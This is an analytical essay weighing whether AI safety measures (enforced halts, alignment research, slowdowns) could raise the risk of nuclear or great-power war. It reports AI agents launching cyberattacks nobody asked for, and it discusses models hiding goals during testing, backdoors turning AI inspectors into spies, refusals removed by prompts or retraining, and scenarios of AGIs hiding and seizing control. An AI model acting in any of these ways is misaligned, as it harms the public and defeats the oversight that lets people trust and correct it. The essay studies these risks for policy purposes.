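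Suppose a halt would halve the chance that AI kills everyone. The table shows how much the halt could raise the chance of nuclear war before it did more harm than good. The middle column is based only on the risk of extinction, assuming a nuclear war has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The last column is based on deaths among people alive today, assuming the war kills 5 billion of the 8.2 billion, a severe estimate.

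| Chance that AI kills everyone without a halt | Acceptable added chance of war, counting extinctions | Acceptable added chance of war, counting deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | 41% |
| 10% | Any | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.8% |

So someone who counts only extinctions could accept a serious danger of nuclear war even if the risk from AI was 1%. Someone who counts deaths could accept a fairly high danger of war if the risk from AI was 50%, but hardly any if it was 1%. The reader's comment about 1% and 50% is therefore reasonable for someone who counts deaths, but not for someone who counts only extinctions.

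The figures in the table assume that the halt succeeds in halving the risk. If enforcement fails, the benefit may disappear but the danger of war remains. Some critics accept that superintelligence might be deadly but doubt that a treaty could prevent its development. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world could tolerate those failures, but it couldn't tolerate even one under a halt on superintelligence. The nuclear treaty also let the five leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt would require the strongest countries to give up a technology from which their companies expect to make enormous profits.

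Another reader of Yudkowsky's article doubted that a halt would help even if everyone obeyed it. He argued that engineers learn from failures in what they build, so they might learn almost nothing about how to make superintelligence safe during a 30-year pause, and people would die whom better medicine could have saved. Yudkowsky's case therefore also depends on researchers being able to make good use of the delay.

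### A strike on a country that refuses to join

The coalition could not ignore outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The danger of a strike depends mainly on its target. A strike on a small country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally could not start a great-power war, but a strike on Russia could. Yudkowsky used Russia as his example. He argued that if the United States, Britain and China believed a Russian data centre might kill everyone, they would not let Russia build it, even if they were certain Russia would answer an air strike with nuclear weapons.

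A government that refused to join would probably not share this belief. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance that superintelligence will bring great wealth and power and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. Such a leader would see an attack on the country's data centres as an attempt by stronger countries to keep it weak. The draft's limits on attacks are meant to ease that fear, but an outsider would have to trust the members to respect them, and it would not have made the members' promise not to retaliate.

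International law would probably not help calm the crisis. The draft describes its strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A reader of a later copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said he knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member that has not attacked a member first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor as a precedent. The reader thought Israel was right to attack, but noted that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it. The UN Security Council condemned it.

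### A crisis over suspected cheating

War could also begin between two members of the agreement. Suppose American intelligence reports 5,000 undeclared AI chips in a Chinese military bunker. The United States could request a special inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection unanimously, so China could veto it. China might do so because it was cheating, or because the bunker held military secrets unrelated to AI.

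The United States could then drop the matter or decide that its evidence was strong enough to attack alone. The council would review the attack afterwards, but condemning it would presumably require a unanimous decision, so the United States could block that too. So when the United States and China suspect each other, the treaty comes close to MAIM, in which each country decides for itself whether to attack.

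A halt also makes suspected cheating more alarming. One hidden data centre changes little while every country is racing, but it might give its owner a decisive lead if all the others have stopped. A false alarm could therefore do great harm. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years before.

The draft reduces one source of false alarms. Under MAIM, governments would have to guess when a rival's model was becoming dangerous, whereas the draft makes any undeclared cluster of more than 16 chips a violation, whatever its use. A cluster big enough for frontier training would also be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity. Accusations about research would be harder to settle. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice, and a government could not easily prove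 that it had no such team.

### A collapse that restarts the race

The agreement could also break down without anyone enforcing it. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to either accept the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence or take the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If one government chose to build it, the others would probably follow.

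The countries would restart from closer positions than they hold now, because the draft requires the United States to give up its lead. A close race leaves little time for safety tests. Preventive war could remain a danger even though no country would start far behind, because the draft lets countries keep their chips and make more. A government that left could train a much larger model within months. Its rivals might then face a large and sudden shift in power, the situation in which Fearon predicts that states will fight.

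Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to respond without a sudden attack. Scher and colleagues rejected the idea because it would also take away the benefits of existing AI. They also describe safeguards that their draft leaves out, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These switches could stop a violator without bombing, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

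Even a halt that collapsed would have some value if researchers made progress on alignment while it lasted. The worst result would be a halt that lasted long enough for chips to accumulate and the United States to lose its lead, but ended before anyone learned how to control superintelligence.

### Could the threat be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a clear threat of force would make using force unnecessary. They imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They argue that even a leader who thought the coalition was mistaken would probably not want to test it. Yudkowsky adds that a coalition that would attack should say so plainly, because he thinks uncertainty about what countries would fight over helped start both world wars.

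Critics say MAIM gives a state little reason to abandon its project. A state threatened with force under a treaty has much more reason to back down, because it knows that its rivals have given up their projects too, and it can keep using existing AI systems under inspection.

The threat of force has to work for as long as the halt lasts, which could be decades. If each year brought a 1% chance that some country forced the coalition to attack or back down, the chance of at least one such crisis over 30 years would be about 26%. The coalition would also have to keep believing that superintelligence is dangerous through many changes of government, even though a successful halt would mean none was ever built to confirm it. Other countries could more easily defy a coalition whose governments had come to doubt the danger.

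The United States tried to win agreement to a similar system in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before the controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto over punishment. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

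MIRI's draft avoids two of the Baruch Plan's main problems. The United States and China would stop at the same time, so neither would have to trust the other to disarm later, and both would keep a veto. The veto makes the treaty easier for them to sign but harder to enforce against either of them. The Baruch Plan's failure suggests that fear of a technology may not be enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and they still could not agree. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the bomb was useful to its owner, while superintelligence would kill its owner too, but that answer works only if leaders believe it before they see any proof.

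In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should be ready to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviets to give way, but he later acknowledged that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. The American government never made the threat, and it did not go to war when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

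## Technical alignment: obedient AI in the hands of rival states

Unlike chip controls, threats of sabotage and enforced treaties, alignment research puts no pressure on a rival government. If an engineer finds a better way to make a model follow instructions, China loses nothing, and Chinese developers can use the method too once she publishes it. Any effect on the risk of war would come from how governments later use the AI.

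A general who can't predict what an AI system will do has good reason to keep it away from anything important. Once the system reliably does what its operators want, the general can let it choose targets, plan campaigns and run a weapons laboratory. Generals in rival countries can do the same. Each side then gets new weapons sooner, has less time to think in a crisis, and sees the other's power growing in ways it can't measure.

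A superintelligence that nobody can control endangers its owner as much as anyone else, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to agree to a ban for their own survival. An obedient one mainly endangers its owner's enemies, so better alignment makes superintelligence more worth having and gives a rival more reason for preventive war. A rival might also attack to stop an uncontrollable system, but then both governments would have the same reason to agree to halt development.

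### Aligned to whose goals?

The worry about war applies mainly to AI aligned to its operator's orders, because it would design a pathogen if a defence ministry told it to, whereas an AI aligned to broader ethical limits would refuse no matter who asked.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) bases this distinction on who belongs to the "alignment target", the group whose goals the system should share. People in the target can use the system against people outside it. If the target included everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders to harm, so alignment does not by definition imply misuse.

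They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its owners' current goals but may not adopt new ones if those goals change. A dynamically aligned system changes its goals to match. Suppose a country trains an AI to help defend its borders, and a new government then decides on conquest. The static system might refuse to help, while the dynamic one would start planning the invasion. But a static system that no longer shares its owners' goals has become misaligned, which brings back the danger of takeover.

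Governments will probably want AI that obeys them within limits they choose. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic" and give examples of states already using them for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same techniques stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. The censorship examples don't concern weapons, but a government that can add refusals to a model can presumably have others removed. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm.

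### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from an apparent dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they assume would be powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI might take over, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An aligned AGI would give that power to the people who control it, who might use it to subjugate everyone else. In an interview collected in *Quotes*, Karnofsky also worries about both AI systems and "the wrong humans" taking over, and says that reducing one danger can increase the other.

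The dilemma is not strict, because alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not aligned enough for anyone to rely on it through a long campaign of conquest. But partial alignment could also leave the risk of takeover nearly as high while letting someone cause a catastrophe with a single order.

Whether the trade-off exists in practice depends on the alignment techniques used, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several common ones make misuse easier. In learning from feedback, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This makes the model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone planning an attack. The training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a little further training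 can remove the refusals altogether. The Anthropic researchers who developed one such method, constitutional AI, acknowledged that their work would make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, developers find the pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it. They can just as easily weaken it and make the model more deceptive. Corrigibility, a long-standing aim of safety research, means that people can correct a system after building it. This protects against takeover, but whoever controls the corrections can point the system at any goal.

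How far someone can misuse a model depends heavily on their access to it. A member of the public can only try to trick a model into misbehaving, whereas its designers can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a malevolent government might coerce the designers. This case matters most for war, because a state that owns or commandeers a developer can bypass every safeguard meant for customers. However, they say little about two rival states that each have an aligned AGI. Their examples mostly involve a small group dominating everyone else, or a malicious user obtaining a biological weapon. An argument about war also needs a reason why the rivals would fight.

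An AGI could in principle resist misuse if its designers gave it a lasting goal of doing so. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and people who fear AI takeover also worry about a system that protects its goals from its own developers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures, and think some could reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release, making companies liable for harm, and having sellers of computing power check who their customers are. They argue that misuse depends on people's motives and on who is watching them, so institutions can influence it more than a sudden takeover. Most of these measures would restrain companies and criminals much better than defence ministries, which can usually exempt themselves.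 Slowing the race is the main exception, because it would also ease the pressure on governments.

### Herd's argument that solving alignment is not enough

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd worries that humanity could solve the technical problem of alignment and still be destroyed. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge like power.

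The owner of the first AGI could then try to stop anyone else from building one, known as a "pivotal act". If AI progress is fairly slow, this would mean sabotaging rival projects with software and then watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread to more and more people, until someone told theirs to hide, build factories underground or in space, improve itself, and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the number of players grows and the first to attack probably wins.

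One reader thought it contradictory to claim both that the first attacker would win and that stopping the other AGIs would be too hard for the first. The reply in the discussion was that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so the first AGI's owner might delay until an attack would be even bloodier. That makes the argument consistent, but it requires that an owner too daunted to attack a few rivals would still want to attack many.

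Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage, except perhaps in biotechnology. Herd thinks that setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them, and that a superintelligence would find better methods than any he can think of. The argument probably depends mainly on who is right, because if defenders can usually survive a first strike and hit back, the situation looks more like nuclear deterrence, which Herd points out has so far held among nine countries.

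A third reply was that everyone would have superhuman advice. If an all-out contest would obviously end in disaster and a cooperative alternative existed, the AI advisers would say so. Such advice, like the better information Kreps hopes for, would help leaders who had misjudged their situation. It would not solve the commitment problem, and an honest adviser might even tell a government that attacking now was its best chance.

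Herd doubted that any of the replies solved the problem. He thinks humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled all the superintelligent systems. He hopes the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI will recognise the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, and share the benefits widely. They would use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This would bring back the dangers of an enforced halt, though violations would be easier to detect.

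In the worst case Herd imagines, an attacker destroys so much that only a new civilisation can follow. Even that may not be extinction in the strict sense, because someone has to survive to start the new civilisation.

### When no peaceful settlement exists, and when leaders miss one

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes two ways that peace could fail while AI rapidly accelerates research. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in maintaining. In a "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it.

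Nuclear deterrence could break down if AI threatened a state's ability to retaliate. Suppose China expects that in a year American AI will be able to locate every Chinese missile submarine and mobile launcher, which would let the United States destroy China's nuclear forces in one strike. The United States could not credibly promise not to strike, so China might prefer to fight before the year was up. Fearon doubts that any AI could make such a strike reliable.

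A failure to navigate can happen over much smaller changes. In the earlier bargaining example, two states dispute something worth 100 points and war costs each of them 10. Suppose AI has reduced the follower's real chance of winning to 40%. War is then worth 30 points to the follower and 50 to the leader, so both would do better under any settlement that gives the follower between 30 and 50. But the follower's generals believe their secret AI programme has raised that chance to 65%. On that belief, war is worth 55 points to the follower, so its government rejects every offer the leader could rationally make.

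Obedient AI makes the first kind of failure more likely, because a state can exploit its advantage only if its systems obey it. It might make the second kind less likely by giving leaders better information. Cotton-Barratt also points out that powerful AI could let dictators hope to rule without other people's support. Nuclear war is unpopular, so a ruler who depends on officers and officials has to consider whether they would go along with it. An AI that obeys every order removes that restraint, so there is reason to build ethical limits even into systems a government controls completely.

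Cotton-Barratt considers the view that rapid AI progress is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. Even this would be alarming, because if the risk were 1% a year, a tenfold cut would remove 0.9 percentage points, while a tenfold rise would add 9. He is unsure whether war, misaligned AI or a permanent totalitarian regime is the greatest danger from AI, but he still thinks misalignment deserves more attention than it gets.

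### What the arsenals would contain otherwise

Whether alignment research adds to the danger depends on what armies would do without it. If they would wait until AI was reliable, better alignment puts more AI into their arsenals. If they wouldn't wait, they would have just as much AI without the research, but it wouldn't always do what its operators want.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how smaller wars affect the danger of losing control of AI, gives reasons to expect the second. War makes delay more dangerous and alignment takes time, so a state at war may accept weaker alignment to gain speed or capability. According to the paper, this is likely, but conflict could also make armies more cautious, since a system that fails in combat can do great military and political damage.

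Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage states to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, particularly weaker states that are falling behind. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. An AI that falls short of superintelligence might miss something that a person would grasp intuitively, and there is extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading systems. Alignment research that fixed these weaknesses would make an accidental war less likely. A misaligned system might also start a nuclear war deliberately, a danger that Cotton-Barratt mentions but leaves out of his analysis.

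Armies would get much of the obedience they need even without safety researchers. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, companies want to align AI with its users because users will pay more for aligned AI. The more distinctive part of safety research is looking for hidden failures, such as a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing other goals. A defence ministry that never noticed such a failure would deploy the model anyway, so fixing it would reduce the risk of takeover without making the ministry any more willing to use AI. This argument is weaker for the most sensitive uses. Before putting an AI in charge of a weapons laboratory or nuclear forces, a careful government would want proof that the AI had no goals of its own, and safety research might supply that proof.

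### Inspectors, arbiters and defences

Aligned AI could also make peace easier to keep. Cotton-Barratt suggests using it for arms inspections, which often fail because a state can't prove it is complying without revealing military secrets. In principle, two governments could jointly examine an AI inspector and let it into a guarded data centre. It would report only whether the work there broke their agreement, and the host would then erase its memory, so the visiting government wouldn't learn how the host's systems worked.

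Cotton-Barratt proposes addressing the commitment problem with an AI arbiter that has the power to enforce a treaty. A state about to pull ahead could, for example, give the arbiter control over part of its computing power, with instructions to shut that computing power down if the state broke its promises. The weaker state would then have less reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues also expect that AGI might make binding commitments possible, but they think states could use them for coercion too. A government could bind itself to carry out a threat, and if two governments did so over the same dispute, neither could back down.

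These uses need more than an obedient AI, since each side has to be sure that the arbiter isn't secretly obeying the other. Developers can hide a "backdoor" in a model, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, and a state could use one to turn an AI inspector into a spy. Methods for detecting hidden goals in a model would therefore help with treaties as well as help prevent takeover.

AI might also help leaders avoid mistakes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could be less prone to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human decisions, and that the wealth it created could ease conflicts over scarce resources. But they also warn that AGI could spread deception on a large scale, and that leaders might trust machine advice too much in a crisis. AI's most useful contribution to preventing extinction may be defences against new weapons, because they would work even if diplomacy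 failed.

Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before anyone has tools that both sides trust enough for these peaceful uses, and says treaties with an AI arbiter are still a long way off. He wants developers to work on these uses early, to shorten the dangerous period.

### What would make alignment research do more harm than good

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of a great-power war this century if AI does not take over first, and that such a war would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, which is Redwood's figure, and that alignment research halves the chance of takeover. The table shows how much either the chance of war or its lethality would have to rise for total extinction risk not to fall.

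| Chance of takeover without the research | Lethality given war would have to rise from 1% to | Or the chance of war would have to rise from 40% to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | Impossible |
| 10% | 4.2% | Impossible |
| 1% | 1.3% | 52% |

Most wars would leave survivors, so unless takeover was already unlikely, making war more frequent could not cancel the research's benefit. To cancel it, the research would have to make war much deadlier. With a 10% chance of takeover, it would have to raise lethality from the central estimate almost to the top of the plausible range. For someone who considers every takeover as bad as extinction, lethality would have to reach about 14%.

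Alignment research could raise the overall risk of extinction if obedient AI let several states develop self-spreading weapons, and if those states would not otherwise have trusted AI with the work. The research would also have to contribute something that companies would not have produced for commercial reasons, and better defences and treaties would have to come too late to offset the danger. Each condition is plausible on its own, but all of them have to hold. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely needs to assume much less, since even a small increase in the lethality of war would outweigh the reduction in takeover risk.

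Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour alignment research that guards against takeover without giving anyone finer control over an AI's behaviour. They recommend robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, and AI control, which limits the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. These methods may do less to reduce the risk of war than the risk of other misuse, because an army would be more willing to deploy a targeting system that the enemy couldn't fool, and control methods could let it use an AI that it didn't fully trust.

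Training AI never to help design self-spreading weapons, and making that refusal hard to remove, would more directly limit how deadly a war could be. Most governments would give up little by accepting this limit, but a government that wanted such a weapon as a last-resort deterrent would be hard to persuade.

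## Slowing AI development and waiting longer among other dangers

AI companies could give researchers more time to work on alignment by developing AI more slowly. Unlike a halt enforced by air strikes, a slowdown need not threaten anyone. But an aligned superintelligence might protect people from many other dangers, including war. If it arrives ten years later, people live with those dangers for ten more years. If a war breaks out in those years that superintelligence would have prevented, the slowdown has backfired, even if it made no single year more dangerous.

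### Accumulating risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, so the total risk grows with time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. A step risk comes from a single event, such as building the first superintelligence. Waiting before the event does not in itself make it more dangerous.

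Delay lowers a transition risk only if people use the time to prepare. If researchers learn nothing about alignment during a ten-year delay, the danger of takeover will be the same at the end, and everyone will have spent ten more years exposed to the risk of war.

The chance of a great-power war accumulates over time, but the chance that such a war kills everyone depends on new weapons, and the invention of each one is a transition of its own. During a long delay in AI development, humanity might go through several such inventions without a superintelligence to help.

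### Is a year of research worth a year of exposure?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the existential risk that a year's delay would remove with the risk it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by one percentage point. For the added risk, he used estimates from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural dangers add a little more. The total is about 0.003 percentage points a year, so by these estimates a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

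McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without adding much risk. At his rate, the total would be about three percentage points.

The case for delay is weaker once McAleese includes other new technologies. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese therefore thinks delay might increase total risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them is growing.

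But the decision to wait another year depends on how the risks change each year, not on their totals for the century. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the risk McAleese thinks a year of research removes. Waiting would increase the overall risk if dangerous inventions were concentrated in the years of delay, or if research progressed at less than a twelfth of his assumed rate.

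His result depends heavily on that rate. He calls it very uncertain but says it only has to be right to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error would not overturn a 300-fold difference, but it could nearly erase a twelvefold one. He also expects research to have diminishing returns, so eventually another year of waiting would add more risk than another year of research removed.

Governments could reduce the other dangers of waiting by slowing other dangerous technologies as well as AI, while speeding up protective ones such as vaccines. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It requires cooperation, and McAleese thinks war matters mainly because it would destroy cooperation and encourage reckless AI development. Computing power would also keep getting cheaper during a delay unless governments slowed its progress too. More groups could then afford to build a superintelligence,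 which could undo some of the safety gained from a long delay.

### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. (Aschenbrenner is the former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build up a lead over China.) In their simplest model, the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Total risk over all time is

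*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

where *δ*(*A*) is the yearly danger at a given level of technology and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology passes through that level. The chance of surviving forever is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. Faster progress makes *Ȧ* larger and *X* smaller, because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology at which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. At twice the speed, it lasts 25 years and the risk is about 2.5%. Stopping halfway would be worst, since the 0.1% annual risk would continue until a catastrophe happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world being sent back to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to survive the nuclear stand-offs again, and if this were repeated enough times, they would presumably fail to survive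 one of them.

Faster progress helps only if later stages are safer, and the paper argues that growing wealth should make them safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The yearly risk rises while dangerous technologies are appearing, then falls as people pay to control them. In one numerical example, the world skips ten years of progress when the risk is 0.1% a year and rising, which raises the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

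Most of the danger of AI takeover comes from developing superintelligence, not from living for years at a given level of technology, so the simplest model does not fit it. For such transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the time it lasts, so total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles total risk. Alignment probably resembles the second case, since developers who rush from one generation of models to the next have less time to learn from each. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, even when governments respond well.

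The main result also assumes that all technology speeds up together and that governments weigh safety properly against consumption. The paper includes a counterexample in which technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls from a positive number to zero. An AI race that sped up capabilities but not alignment would be much like this case.

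So the growth model is a good argument against slowing all technology but a poor one against slowing AI in particular. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more guarded claim that if any risky technology already exists, the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high, and going slower than that has no safety benefit. Progress could still be too fast, and AI that rapidly improves itself is the most likely example.

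### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

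When he assumes people can choose the date, the best delay is often a few months or years. He recommends moving quickly until artificial general intelligence is ready, then pausing before its full release, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study.

The recommendation depends on whose interests count. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly improvement in the odds of a safe transition is larger than the yearly danger from everything else. We can apply this rule to different dangers by assuming that the risk of takeover starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The yearly risk of extinction-level war in the table is Clare's estimate of a 0.1% to 1% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022.

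| Danger that continues during the wait | Chance per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level war, low estimate | 0.0013% | 64 years |
| Extinction-level war, high estimate | 0.013% | 42 years |
| Ord's other new technologies | 0.08% | 24 years |
| Ordinary death, for someone alive today | 2.5% | None |

Someone who wants to prevent extinction should therefore be willing to wait for decades, while someone who cares only about how long people alive today will live should hardly wait at all. Bostrom would probably not dispute this. He leaves the question of how to minimise existential risk for later work, and notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right for someone who also cares about future generations.

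Decision-makers may not share that concern. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than humanity as a whole. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, and many heads of government are old.

Bostrom cites the risk of war as a reason to keep the pause short. He thinks AI close to general intelligence might spread the ability to make new biological weapons, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to set off a major war. But the pause itself could also raise the risk of war, because it would come just when a rival could see that superintelligence was nearly ready and might still have time to attack.

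### What ten years of delay would cost

At the even rates in the table, ten years of delay adds between 0.013 and 0.13 percentage points to the risk of an extinction-level war. If the delay cuts the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point, it is clearly worthwhile for someone who considers takeover as bad as extinction. For someone who counts only extinctions and accepts Redwood's guess that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, the delay prevents 0.25 points of extinction risk from takeover, about twice the highest estimate of the added war risk.

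The result changes if the danger of war is not spread evenly, or if superintelligence would not end it.

| Assumption about war | Added risk of extinction from war, in points | Worth a 1-point cut in takeover risk? | Worth it if only extinctions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 78 years | 0.013 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes |
| Half the risk falls in the ten years of delay | 0.05 to 0.5 | Yes | Only at the lower estimates |
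| All the risk falls in the ten years of delay | 0.1 to 1 | Yes, or break-even | Only at the lower estimates |
| Superintelligence would not end the risk | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The pressure for preventive war could make fighting more likely than usual during the delay. But most of the century's extinction risk would fall in those ten years only if weapons deadlier than today's were developed before superintelligence.

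The last row is at least as plausible as the others. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence could remove all other existential risks. If several rival governments each had an obedient one, war would remain possible whether superintelligence came early or late. Delay might even reduce the total risk. If superintelligent weapons doubled the yearly risk from 0.013 to 0.026 percentage points, delaying them by ten years would avoid 0.13 points of risk by 2100.

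These rows omit delays that themselves make war more likely, for example by prolonging the uncertain wait that Kreps considers most dangerous. If a war has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a delay would have to raise the chance of war by 25 percentage points to cancel a benefit of 0.25 points. Waiting alone seems unlikely to raise it that much, though a delay that one country imposed on another might.

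### The slowdown Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

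He saw little point in the six-month pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models. If he is right, a delay now would meet the condition that makes delay useful.

Two years of delay would add between 0.0026 and 0.026 percentage points to the risk of an extinction-level war at the even rates. Cutting takeover risk by about 0.03 points would justify the delay, or about 0.1 points if only extinctions count. If takeover risk were even 1%, and half of it came from too little time for alignment, the two years would have to remove only a small part of that half. So the danger of waiting is a weak objection to Amodei's proposal.

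The parts of his plan that concern China are more likely to affect the risk of war. He first wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A slowdown on these terms gives the American government another reason to hold China back.

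### What has been done since

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

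In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic said the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

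On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to require outside audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposes stopping or pausing development. The Straits Times reports that he wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

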